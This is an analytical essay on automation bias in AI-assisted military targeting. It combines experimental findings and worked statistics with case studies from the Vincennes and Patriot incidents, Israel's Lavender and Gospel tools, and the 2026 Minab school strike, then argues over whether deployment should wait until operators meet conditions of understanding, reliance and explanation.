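Pressure from a commander differs from a short deadline because it changes what the analyst expects to happen to her if she objects. Hay argues that an officer who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can argue that he used the most advanced tool available. If Hay is right, some officers will follow the AI's advice even when they doubt it.

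Evaluators can separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of pressure from the commander by giving every team the same time per case. In half the teams, the commander announces the deadline once. In the others, the commander asks for progress every ten minutes, reads out the number of approved targets and praises the fastest analyst. The evaluators then compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepts. Because the commander is also being tested, they should record how he responds when an analyst asks for more time.

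Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to counter this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots different accountability demands in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that automation bias appears to vary with factors including accountability, the task and the interface.

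The pilots in the same experiment were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. A hurried analyst could make the same mistake in good faith, which is another reason to compare her account with the logs.

### The 400 trials under pressure

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example, who judged 400 buildings with a system that was right about 340 of them, repeats the test with an equivalent set under a tight deadline. Suppose also that her first answers are as accurate as before, which is optimistic under a deadline, but that she now accepts the system's advice much more readily.

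| | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice taken | 68 of 85 (80%) | 77 of 85 (91%) |
| Bad advice resisted | 27 of 45 (60%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Final answers that match the system's | 356 of 400 (89%) | 383 of 400 (96%) |
| System errors that get past her | 33 of 60 (55%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Correct final answers | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 341 of 400 (85.25%) |

The last row comes from (255 + 77 + 9) / 400, where 255 is the number of cases in which she and the system were both right from the start. Accuracy falls by only 2.25 percentage points because her nine extra corrections offset half of the 18 extra system errors she accepts. The system alone would have scored 85%, so her review now adds one correct answer in 400 cases.

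A commander who sees only the accuracy figures could reasonably attribute the drop to chance, since two tests of 400 cases often differ by that much. The fall in resistance is much too large to be chance if the cases are independent. The 95% intervals for resistance are 0.45 to 0.73 without pressure and 0.11 to 0.34 with it.

The loss does more harm when the system gets worse. Snow might cut the system's accuracy to 60% while the analyst's first answers stay 75% correct. She would then finish with 75% of the cases right at her unpressured rates of uptake and resistance, but about 65% at her pressured rates. Overall accuracy in good weather can therefore hide the loss of the human check until the unit most needs that check.

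An experiment with real people produced the same pattern, although it tested the effect of an aid rather than of pressure. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students track a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not.

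People with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for people without it, but they made two kinds of error when the aid was wrong. When it failed to report six of the events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, while people without an aid missed 0.18. When it gave six wrong instructions, they followed 3.92 on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was right 94% of the time.

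### How many minutes each reviewer has

To choose a realistic deadline for an exercise, evaluators can start from the number of targets and the number of people who check them. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets to review in 24 hours and ten reviewers always on duty, which takes about 30 people on eight-hour shifts:

24 × 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

If two reviewers must check each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because staffing in real campaigns is not public and staffs prepare many targets in advance. The calculation also assumes that targets arrive evenly and that nobody eats, briefs a superior or hands over a shift. If half of the targets arrive within four hours, the time falls to 4.8 minutes per target, or 2.4 minutes for each of two reviewers.

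The exercise can measure how long a proper check takes. Evaluators time experienced analysts as they open the images, trace the reports to their origins and read the brief. If there are 1,000 targets a day and each needs two ten-minute checks, the headquarters must have 14 reviewers on duty around the clock (1,000 × 2 × 10 / 1,440 ≈ 13.9). With only ten, it has to review fewer targets, take longer or accept worse checks, and the commander should make that choice before the campaign.

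Splitting the time between two people can still be worthwhile. Suppose one reviewer with 14.4 minutes catches 60% of the wrong targets. Two reviewers with 7.2 minutes each will together catch more if each catches at least 37% alone and their mistakes are independent. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably start from different evidence. In the same study, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unannounced events, so reviewers need to spend part of those 7.2 minutes looking for what the software didn't flag, such as what the building next door is used for.

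## Real operations that went wrong, judged by the three conditions

Real cases are worth studying because the people in them faced real danger and deadlines, but the cases are harder to interpret than experiments. In an experiment, researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. After a real strike, investigators have to work backwards from the damage, and they often publish only part of what they learn. No inquiry into these cases used the three conditions, so any judgement about which conditions failed is analysis, not an official finding.

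### The Vincennes, where the crew contradicted its own system

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. Aegis followed rules that engineers had written and learned nothing from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense.

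The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes to decide what the aircraft was. His crew told him it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending and speeding up.

The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The aircraft had climbed steadily, was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired, and was transmitting a civilian transponder code. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

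The error probably began with one misread signal. An operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. According to the inquiry, he had probably selected the airliner on his screen but left the device that queries transponders pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas, so he may have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the team believed that an F-14 was coming, some members unconsciously made later readings fit that belief, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended changes to the displays, including showing altitude on the large screens that the captain watched.

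Understanding appears to have failed on a narrow but fatal point, because the operator didn't realise which patch of sky or runway his query covered. Reliance failed as well, since correct altitude readings were available and the crew reported the opposite. This fits neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion very well, because the crew thought they were reporting what the computer showed. They weren't following bad advice from it, and there is no sign that they distrusted it. Telling them to trust the system less, or more, would not have helped. The pausing test described earlier might have, because people taking it must say, in the middle of a busy scenario, what the screen shows.

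The crew's accounts of the decision were sincere and partly false. Investigators could correct them only because the ship had kept the tapes.

### Patriot, where crews followed the system

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crewmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system and, like Aegis in 1988, ran on written rules rather than modern AI. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

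A board of inquiry report, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had based them on many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with anyone else. The Army had fully trained the crew, but the training covered generic threats, not the ones Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

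On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had done well against Iraqi missiles. But its largely automatic way of operating suited a mass missile attack, and this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a rare mistake matters. If the software misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its missile alarms. (Many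 sorties never went near a Patriot.) A crew trained mainly on scenarios with real attacks would expect almost no false alarms.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET report (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), uses air-defence incidents in the Army and the Navy as one of its case studies. The two services used similar systems differently. The Army ran Patriot in a largely automatic mode and taught crews to trust it, so a crew's main task was to stop an engagement it thought was wrong. The Navy left more of the decision with the crew and let a ship's commander choose how much Aegis would do by itself. According to the report, the Army's rules and training encouraged automation bias.

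That explanation of the Patriot shootings is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer overall. The crew of the Vincennes, a Navy ship, overrode correct data and killed far more people than the Patriot crews did when they accepted incorrect data. Leaving the decision with the crew protects against the computer's mistakes but allows the crew to make its own. Two services and a handful of incidents are too little evidence to tell which risk is greater.

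Of the three conditions, understanding failed most clearly in the Tornado case, because nobody had taught the crew what a false alarm looked like. It is harder to say whether the crew relied on the system too much. They had a minute to decide, no friendly signal and poor communications, so they may have had no evidence that could have shown them the label was wrong. An evaluator who planted that error in a test might have had to leave it out of the crew's score. The crew could still have explained their decision perfectly well by saying that the system had labelled the target a missile, that it was coming towards them and that it had sent no friendly reply.

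### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army used two targeting tools in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender identifies people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers and shared it with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of its entries and finding that about 90% were right.

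One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, the check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another source defended the practice, saying a junior militant didn't justify more staff time in wartime.

The army rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Later reporting also suggests that the check covered more than the target's sex. The Washington Post wrote in December 2024 that the army required one piece of intelligence from a human source to confirm a Lavender prediction, down from two.

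These statements can't all describe the same practice, but more than one may be true. The officer was describing what he did, which may differ from what the directive told analysts to do. He may also have been unusual, or have counted only the last step in a longer process. Six anonymous sources can establish that some approvals were this fast, but not how many. Logs of how long analysts spent on each case would settle this, if the army has them, but nobody outside the army has seen them.

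If the officers' account is accurate, a list of 37,000 names with 90% accuracy contained about 3,700 wrong entries. Nearly everyone on the list was a man, so checking that the target was a man would have caught almost none of these errors. Resistance to bad advice would therefore have been close to zero.

This would be a failure of reliance that the organisation chose, because the officers knew about the 10% error rate and their superiors accepted it. The officers understood at least that much about the tool, but they could hardly have explained an individual decision beyond saying that the name was on the list. None of these conclusions follows if the army's account is accurate.

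The Gospel raises a different problem, which concerns its data. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported in a review of the May 2021 fighting that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the army had thrown away the material whenever analysts decided that something was not a target. Without examples of harmless buildings, software can't easily learn to recognise them, and evaluators can't measure its false alarms. The institute hoped that the army had since fixed this.

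Claims about the Gospel's output also seem to conflict. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the army until early 2023, said that in May 2021 the system produced 100 targets a day and that forces attacked half of them. At that rate, Israel would have attacked about 550 of the Gospel's targets over 11 days of fighting, but only about 200 of the roughly 1,500 targets it struck reportedly came from the system.

### How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

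On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

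Sources give different death tolls. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In early April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). KEYT, an American television station, reported that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials who put the total at 168 or more, so state media may have reported a total as the number of children, although nobody has confirmed this. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed and is close to Bloomberg's.

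The error began years before the war and before Maven was involved. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By about 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, but the American record still listed the site as a military facility.

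That record came from MIDB, a 1980s database that often depends on people typing in updates. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military's authoritative targeting data still rely on MIDB, six years after GAO described its "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, MARS, is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both, had also long given Iran's navy a low priority, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article in the Oman Observer. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify a target with newer imagery, but the imagery at Minab was reportedly seven years old.

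At least one intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded remarks about the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody corrected the database. For almost seven years, the American intelligence system therefore held information that could have saved the school, but in a place where the people who planned the strike would not see it.

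Then planners ran short of time. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left only days to assess and approve all the targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists, including checking how each target served the aims of the operation, used to take hours, but with Maven staff did much of the work in several minutes.

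People still had to review the recommendation. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all had a part in this process, and confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high at every stage. If everyone started from the same database entry, their checks weren't meaningfully independent.

Two further checks might have helped. Commanders can order "target vetting", in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether the command used this optional procedure. The other check was a review by civilian-harm specialists, which was optional but had become routine. The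 defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one. The team had no part in the planning and did not look at Minab. Investigators don't know whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site.

### Stale intelligence or reliance on AI

Two accounts of the strike appear to contradict each other. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The compound was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed public information about the school or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have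 been unlikely to make this mistake, because searching the internet or comparing old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Military Times, also thought the coordinates were at fault and not the AI, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike.

The officials cited by Bloomberg agree that the record was out of date. But they say some staff at Central Command also relied too much on the AI in Maven. In particular, some expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that neither the data in Maven nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence is its responsibility. It also denied that any evidence points to a failure of its software.

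The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one covers the source of the error and the other why nobody stopped it. An outdated record can put a school on a target list without any AI, but a planner who expects a warning about outdated records and doesn't get one has less reason to check for himself. Albergotti's best argument, that software could have spotted the new walls, fits with Bloomberg's account. Staff could have asked for an automated comparison of the images if they had noticed an anomaly, and he says it's unclear whether anyone did. People who assumed Maven was already checking would have had little reason to ask.

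Bloomberg's evidence on reliance is better than Albergotti's. Its sources took part in the inquiry, while Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had submitted their findings. Bloomberg's evidence is still thin, because the officials are anonymous and were limited in what they could share. They have given no figure for how many people held the mistaken belief, and they have not said whether any of those people handled the Minab target. Many outlets have since reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but most are repeating Bloomberg, so they don't add independent support.

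The role of language models is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times article says that Claude doesn't directly create targets. Nothing published shows that any language model chose the school. Hardly anyone disputes that a human made the final decision. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed this, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

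### Which conditions failed at Minab

What follows is analysis, and the Pentagon's report could overturn parts of it.

Understanding is the condition with the strongest evidence of failure. Maven's maker says the system was never meant to flag old intelligence, so if some staff believed it would, they were wrong about what it did. That mistake is easy to make, because a map that combines more than 150 sources of data looks as if it would flag conflicts between them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that people who use such tools often understand them differently from the contract. Evaluators could easily have tested each planner's understanding by asking, "What will Maven show you if this entry is seven years old and the building has changed?" and then running the case in front of them.

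Reliance probably failed too, through an error of omission, in which a person takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. But to show that a particular reviewer relied too much on Maven, an investigator would need to know whether the screen showed the date of the imagery or offered a newer photograph. Nobody has published these details, or the number of proposed targets that the staff rejected.

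Scores for uptake and resistance would have been of limited use here, because a unit could have scored well and still bombed the school. A planner working alone from the same old record might also have called the site military, and the resistance score excludes mistakes that the person and the system share. Planners needed to check the building independently, which depends on evidence and time as much as on attitude towards the software.

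Someone may be able to explain the decision even if the government has not. Investigators evidently reconstructed a great deal, including a remark that someone had typed seven years earlier, although President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The records seem good enough to trace the label. It remains unknown whether the people who approved the target could truthfully say what they had checked.

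Operators who met all three conditions might not have prevented the strike. A planner who knew that Maven didn't check the age of its data would still have seen a military label from the official database and had a thousand other targets to review. She also could not have fixed the earlier failures in the database and the timetable. But she would have had a reason to look at a recent photograph of the site, because its imagery was from 2019.

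### An unpublished inquiry and a UN finding

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A preliminary assessment had already put the United States at fault when OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported on 11 March that a formal investigation had begun. Adm. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, and Central Command then kept them under review. An official told KEYT that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required a further look. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

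The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff in October that the report would not come out until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, which may not help much while the Pentagon says the work isn't complete. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no date.

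In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a Reuters report. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target worse than negligence, because US forces had struck while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian building. The White House replied that the Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The mission can't convict anyone, but prosecutors could use its findings.

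The charge of recklessness depends on what people knew. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe staff who were highly confident that the site was military, and someone who is confident in a mistake isn't aware of the risk in the ordinary sense. But the Defense Department as a whole knew that its target database was old and slow to change. In the mid-2010s its staff had found targeting data for Syria that were 10 or 20 years out of date, and from 2017 they had spent more than a year updating critical targets in North Korea. No court has decided whether that general knowledge is enough for recklessness about one building. For an operator, understanding any system that uses records includes knowing how often those records are out of date.

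### What has changed since

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners receive more open-source information about civilian activity, and the command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Under the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April, commands should also consider criteria for positively identifying a target.

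Using public information is an improvement, because a school's website or a listing on a map doesn't come from the old database. An enemy could invent such a listing to protect a command post, so it should prompt a closer look rather than settle the question. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but we can't judge how well the checks work without knowing how many anomalies there were in total.

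The change also makes the mistaken belief from February partly true, because Maven now flags some outdated intelligence. Planners will have better reason to expect a warning, and will be more likely to take the lack of one as a sign that a target is current. Suppose 1,000 planned targets include 20 outdated entries, and analysts working without the check would find 10 of them. If the check finds 15 and the analysts stop looking, five errors get through, half as many as before. If it finds only eight and they stop looking, 12 get through, two more than before. If it finds 15 and the analysts keep looking and find half of the rest, only two or three remain. The command needs to measure how many outdated entries the check finds and how many the analysts find, using old targets whose history it knows, and tell its planners the results.

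Maven still can't correct MIDB, the authoritative database, by itself. If an analyst accepts Maven's warning and removes a building from today's list, someone also has to change the building's entry in MIDB. Otherwise, one system will have the correction while another still has the error, as happened in 2019.

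## Whether deployment should wait until all three conditions hold

Operators who met all three conditions might not have saved the school in Minab, so nobody should argue for waiting on the grounds that ready operators prevent every mistake. The argument for waiting is more modest. It concerns how much a person's approval is worth, and it has four premises:

1. When a system only recommends, the operator's check is the main protection against its mistakes.
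2. An operator who lacks understanding, appropriate reliance or the ability to explain decisions will leave some of those mistakes uncorrected.
3. Tests before deployment can identify such operators accurately enough to be useful.
4. Letting them use the system does more harm than making the unit wait.

If all four are true, a commander should not deploy the system until the people who will use it have passed all three kinds of test.

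### How well the premises hold up

When governments answer criticism by pointing to the human who approves, they accept that catching the system's errors depends on the operator's check. This is true of most targeting but not of every use. If a fuel forecast is wrong, the unit that runs short will complain even if the planner noticed nothing. In targeting, waiting for operators to improve won't help with wrong labels that no analyst could detect from a desk. If such labels are common, the unit should stop using the tool for that kind of target.

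The tests are fallible, but only very bad ones would be useless. Suppose 70 of a unit's 100 analysts are good enough, and a test passes 95% of those 70 and 10% of the other 30. About 66 or 67 good analysts pass, along with three weak ones. Weak analysts then make up about 4% of those who pass, compared with 30% of the unit, and three or four good analysts wrongly fail. A fail is more informative than a pass because most tests are easier than wartime work. An analyst who misses half of the errors planted in a test after a full night's sleep will probably do no better in a campaign, but one who catches nearly all of them might do worse in a campaign than on the test.

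The easiest way to judge whether all three abilities matter is to consider cases in which one is missing. Most of the serious objections dispute the premise about harm.

### Two conditions out of three

An analyst might understand her detector and explain her decisions honestly, but still not rely on it appropriately. She knows that it confuses fuel trucks with launchers, but on the third night of a campaign, with 60 flags left and two hours to review them, she accepts them all. One is a fuel truck parked beside a clinic. The next day she tells the inquiry what happened, including that she had a second image and didn't open it. Her account helps the inquiry but can't undo the harm to the people at the clinic. A reliance test at the same tempo would have exposed the problem beforehand, and the commander could have shortened the list or added a second analyst.

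Another analyst accepts a flag only if the score is above 90% and fresh tracks lead to the building. This rule works well in summer, so she passes a reliance test on recorded cases, and she describes the rule accurately when asked. But she doesn't know that engineers checked the scores only on images from dry months. In November farmers put their machinery away, leaving tracks in the mud, and the detector gives a barn with a harvester in it a score of 93%. She follows her rule and accepts the flag. If she had understood how engineers checked the scores, she would have had a reason to doubt them when the weather changed. A reliance test covers only the kinds of case that evaluators include, and understanding helps an operator with the others.

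The last analyst understands the system and usually judges well, but she can't say afterwards what she checked, and her notes read "looks good". She proposes striking a warehouse because two reports place rockets there. When the commander asks why, she tells him that the evidence is strong, and he approves. The warehouse held grain, and both reports came from the same informant. Nobody can work out that this misled her, so the duplicate stays in the database and misleads a colleague a week later. If she had told the commander that she was relying on two reports, he might have asked where they came from. Even if he hadn't, investigators could have found the duplicate before the second strike.

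An operator's inability to explain decisions is the weakest of the three reasons to delay deployment. Explanations mostly help other people find errors later, whereas an operator who accepts wrong targets does harm on her first shift. If a unit has to deploy in an emergency with one condition unmet, it should be this one, and a colleague can partly make up for it by recording what the operator checks. This arrangement should be temporary, because the longer a campaign continues, the more often an untraced error can recur. The legal duties to verify targets and investigate suspected crimes also apply from the first day.

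### Why the same people have to pass all three

Suppose 90% of a unit's 100 analysts passed each of the three tests. Anywhere from 70 to 90 of them could have passed all three, so the unit may be less than 90% ready.

- If the same ten people failed every test, 90 passed all three.
- If a different ten failed each test, 30 people failed something and 70 passed all three.
- If the results are independent, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so about 73 passed all three.

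If 80% of analysts pass each test, the share who pass all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, or about 51% if the results are independent. Careful people may do well on every test, which would bring the figure closer to 80%. But fluent talkers may pass the explanation test and fail the others, which would lower it. Only a count can establish the actual figure, so a unit should report how many of its analysts passed all three tests and which ones.

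A unit can only partly divide these abilities among its staff, with one person who understands the software, another who has good judgement and a third who writes clearly. An expert can set a rule that nobody uses the detector in snow, but the analyst at the desk still has to notice that it is snowing in the image, and only she knows why she accepted the label.

The shortfall grows when several people must act in turn. Suppose 73% of each group (analysts, legal advisers and commanders) have passed the tests for their role. If each shift consists of one person chosen at random from each group, all three will have passed on only about 39% of shifts (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73). Choosing only from people who have passed removes this shortfall.

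Requiring analysts to pass all three tests also means that more good analysts will fail by bad luck. If an able analyst has a 5% chance of failing each test, she has about a 14% chance of failing at least one. She should be able to retake a failed test once, with new cases.

### The cost of waiting

The United States adopted the argument for speed as official policy in January 2026. In the Department of War's strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "imperfect alignment", a term AI researchers usually use for systems that don't behave as people intended. One of the seven projects he ordered is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He wanted a first demonstration to users within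 six months.

There is a serious moral argument for deploying before all three conditions hold. Enemy launchers can keep firing while analysts are being tested, and if a tool finds a launcher a day earlier, the people that launcher would have killed survive. Deaths caused by delay are rarely counted, because boards of inquiry examine strikes that hit the wrong building far more often than strikes that came too late. An opponent who fields such tools earlier also has more time to learn from using them.

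Whether this argument holds depends on quantities that a commander can at least estimate. Suppose training and testing take three weeks, and that with the tool the unit would destroy five more launchers a week, each of which would otherwise kill two people. Waiting then leads to 10 deaths a week, or 30 in all. Suppose also that unready operators approve two more wrong strikes a week than ready ones, and that each kills four people. Immediate release then leads to eight deaths a week, or 24 over the same three weeks, which is fewer than the 30 from waiting. But the deaths from waiting stop once the operators are ready, while the deaths from the extra wrong strikes continue for as long as the operators remain unready. They reach 32 by the end of the fourth week and over 200 after six months.

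These figures are invented, and the sum treats soldiers and civilians as interchangeable, which the law of war does not. It still shows that a supporter of immediate release has to establish either that the campaign will be short or that the operators will quickly become ready without the tests. The sum also assumes that unready operators get the tool's full benefit. This overstates the benefit, because every wrong strike uses a munition that the unit could have fired at a launcher.

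The strategy is less hostile to testing than its tone suggests, or at least its position is less clear. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to several things, including test and evaluation. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers to testing "operational risks". He may have meant that tests hold up deployment, or that something holds up the tests. If he meant the latter, a supplier's refusal to hand over its error data is a blocker that officials should remove. The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, which presumably include much of the department's own policy on what users must understand.

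The incentives favour speed more clearly. Hegseth ordered measures of how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. He ordered no measure of whether users catch a system's errors. A programme that holds a tool back for three weeks will therefore score worse on these measures than one that doesn't. But under the strategy, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose funding, so units will be using these tools on exercises anyway. Evaluators could seed errors there with little extra work. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators "within days not years", and a count of the errors they missed would provide it.

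### People without AI also make mistakes

People make targeting errors too, which critics of AI targeting sometimes overlook. The crew of the Vincennes contradicted correct readings, and people left the Minab school on a list of military sites for years. If officers using the old method hit ten wrong buildings in every hundred, and half-trained officers using AI hit seven, officers would hit three more wrong buildings in every hundred under a rule that delays the AI.

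This objection is right that the system's supporters and critics should both compare the same unit with and without the tool, on the same cases. An operator who can't explain her decisions with AI may not be able to explain them without it either, in which case the tool didn't cause the problem. It would be odd to reject the tool for failing a standard that the present method also fails, unless the tool makes that failure more harmful.

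A more accurate AI system will often produce more errors in total, because it increases the number of decisions. Suppose a staff without AI proposes 30 targets a day and 10% are wrong. With AI it proposes 300 a day and 5% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 3 a day to 15. The staff also finds 285 real targets a day instead of 27, which may shorten the war. A commander may accept that trade, but can't justify it by accuracy alone. The commander could also keep to 30 targets a day, and the lower error rate would then cut the wrong ones to one or two.

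Comparing accuracy alone can also favour a human check that contributes very little. Under pressure, the analyst in the 400-trial example got about 85% right, only one more correct answer than the system alone. A commander who wouldn't let the software choose targets without a reviewer shouldn't accept a reviewer who adds so little.

### Dogs, handlers and systems nobody can explain

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that armed forces put too much weight on explanations. In Wood's view, soldiers need to be able to predict when a system will work and when it won't, but they don't need to know why. Soldiers already use many weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, and they learn the weapons' limits in training without becoming engineers.

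Explanations may make matters worse. Short ones can leave out whatever misled the system, and full ones take too long to read during a battle. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heatmap meant to show why a model identified a husky in a photograph looked almost the same as the heatmap for a transverse flute. He also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another.

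Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes instead that soldiers stop thinking of themselves as users of an opaque system and become its handlers, much like the handlers of military assault dogs. He builds the proposal on a comparison with his own dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart at least six ways in which Buddy sniffs, and he knows which one means that Buddy has found food and needs to be on the lead. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is "faster and more frantic", but the stranger would not know what it was faster than. Soldiers acting as handlers would take part in the system's training alongside engineers, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide when to let it act and would answer for the results, and afterwards they would help to find out what went wrong.

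Little of this conflicts with the three conditions. Wood criticizes explanations of a system's outputs, while the third condition concerns the operator's account of her own decision, which a handler can give without knowing how the system works inside. He also asks for more understanding than the tests described earlier require, since few analysts have spent weeks trying to make their detector fail. Armed forces should probably adopt that part of his proposal for any system they train themselves.

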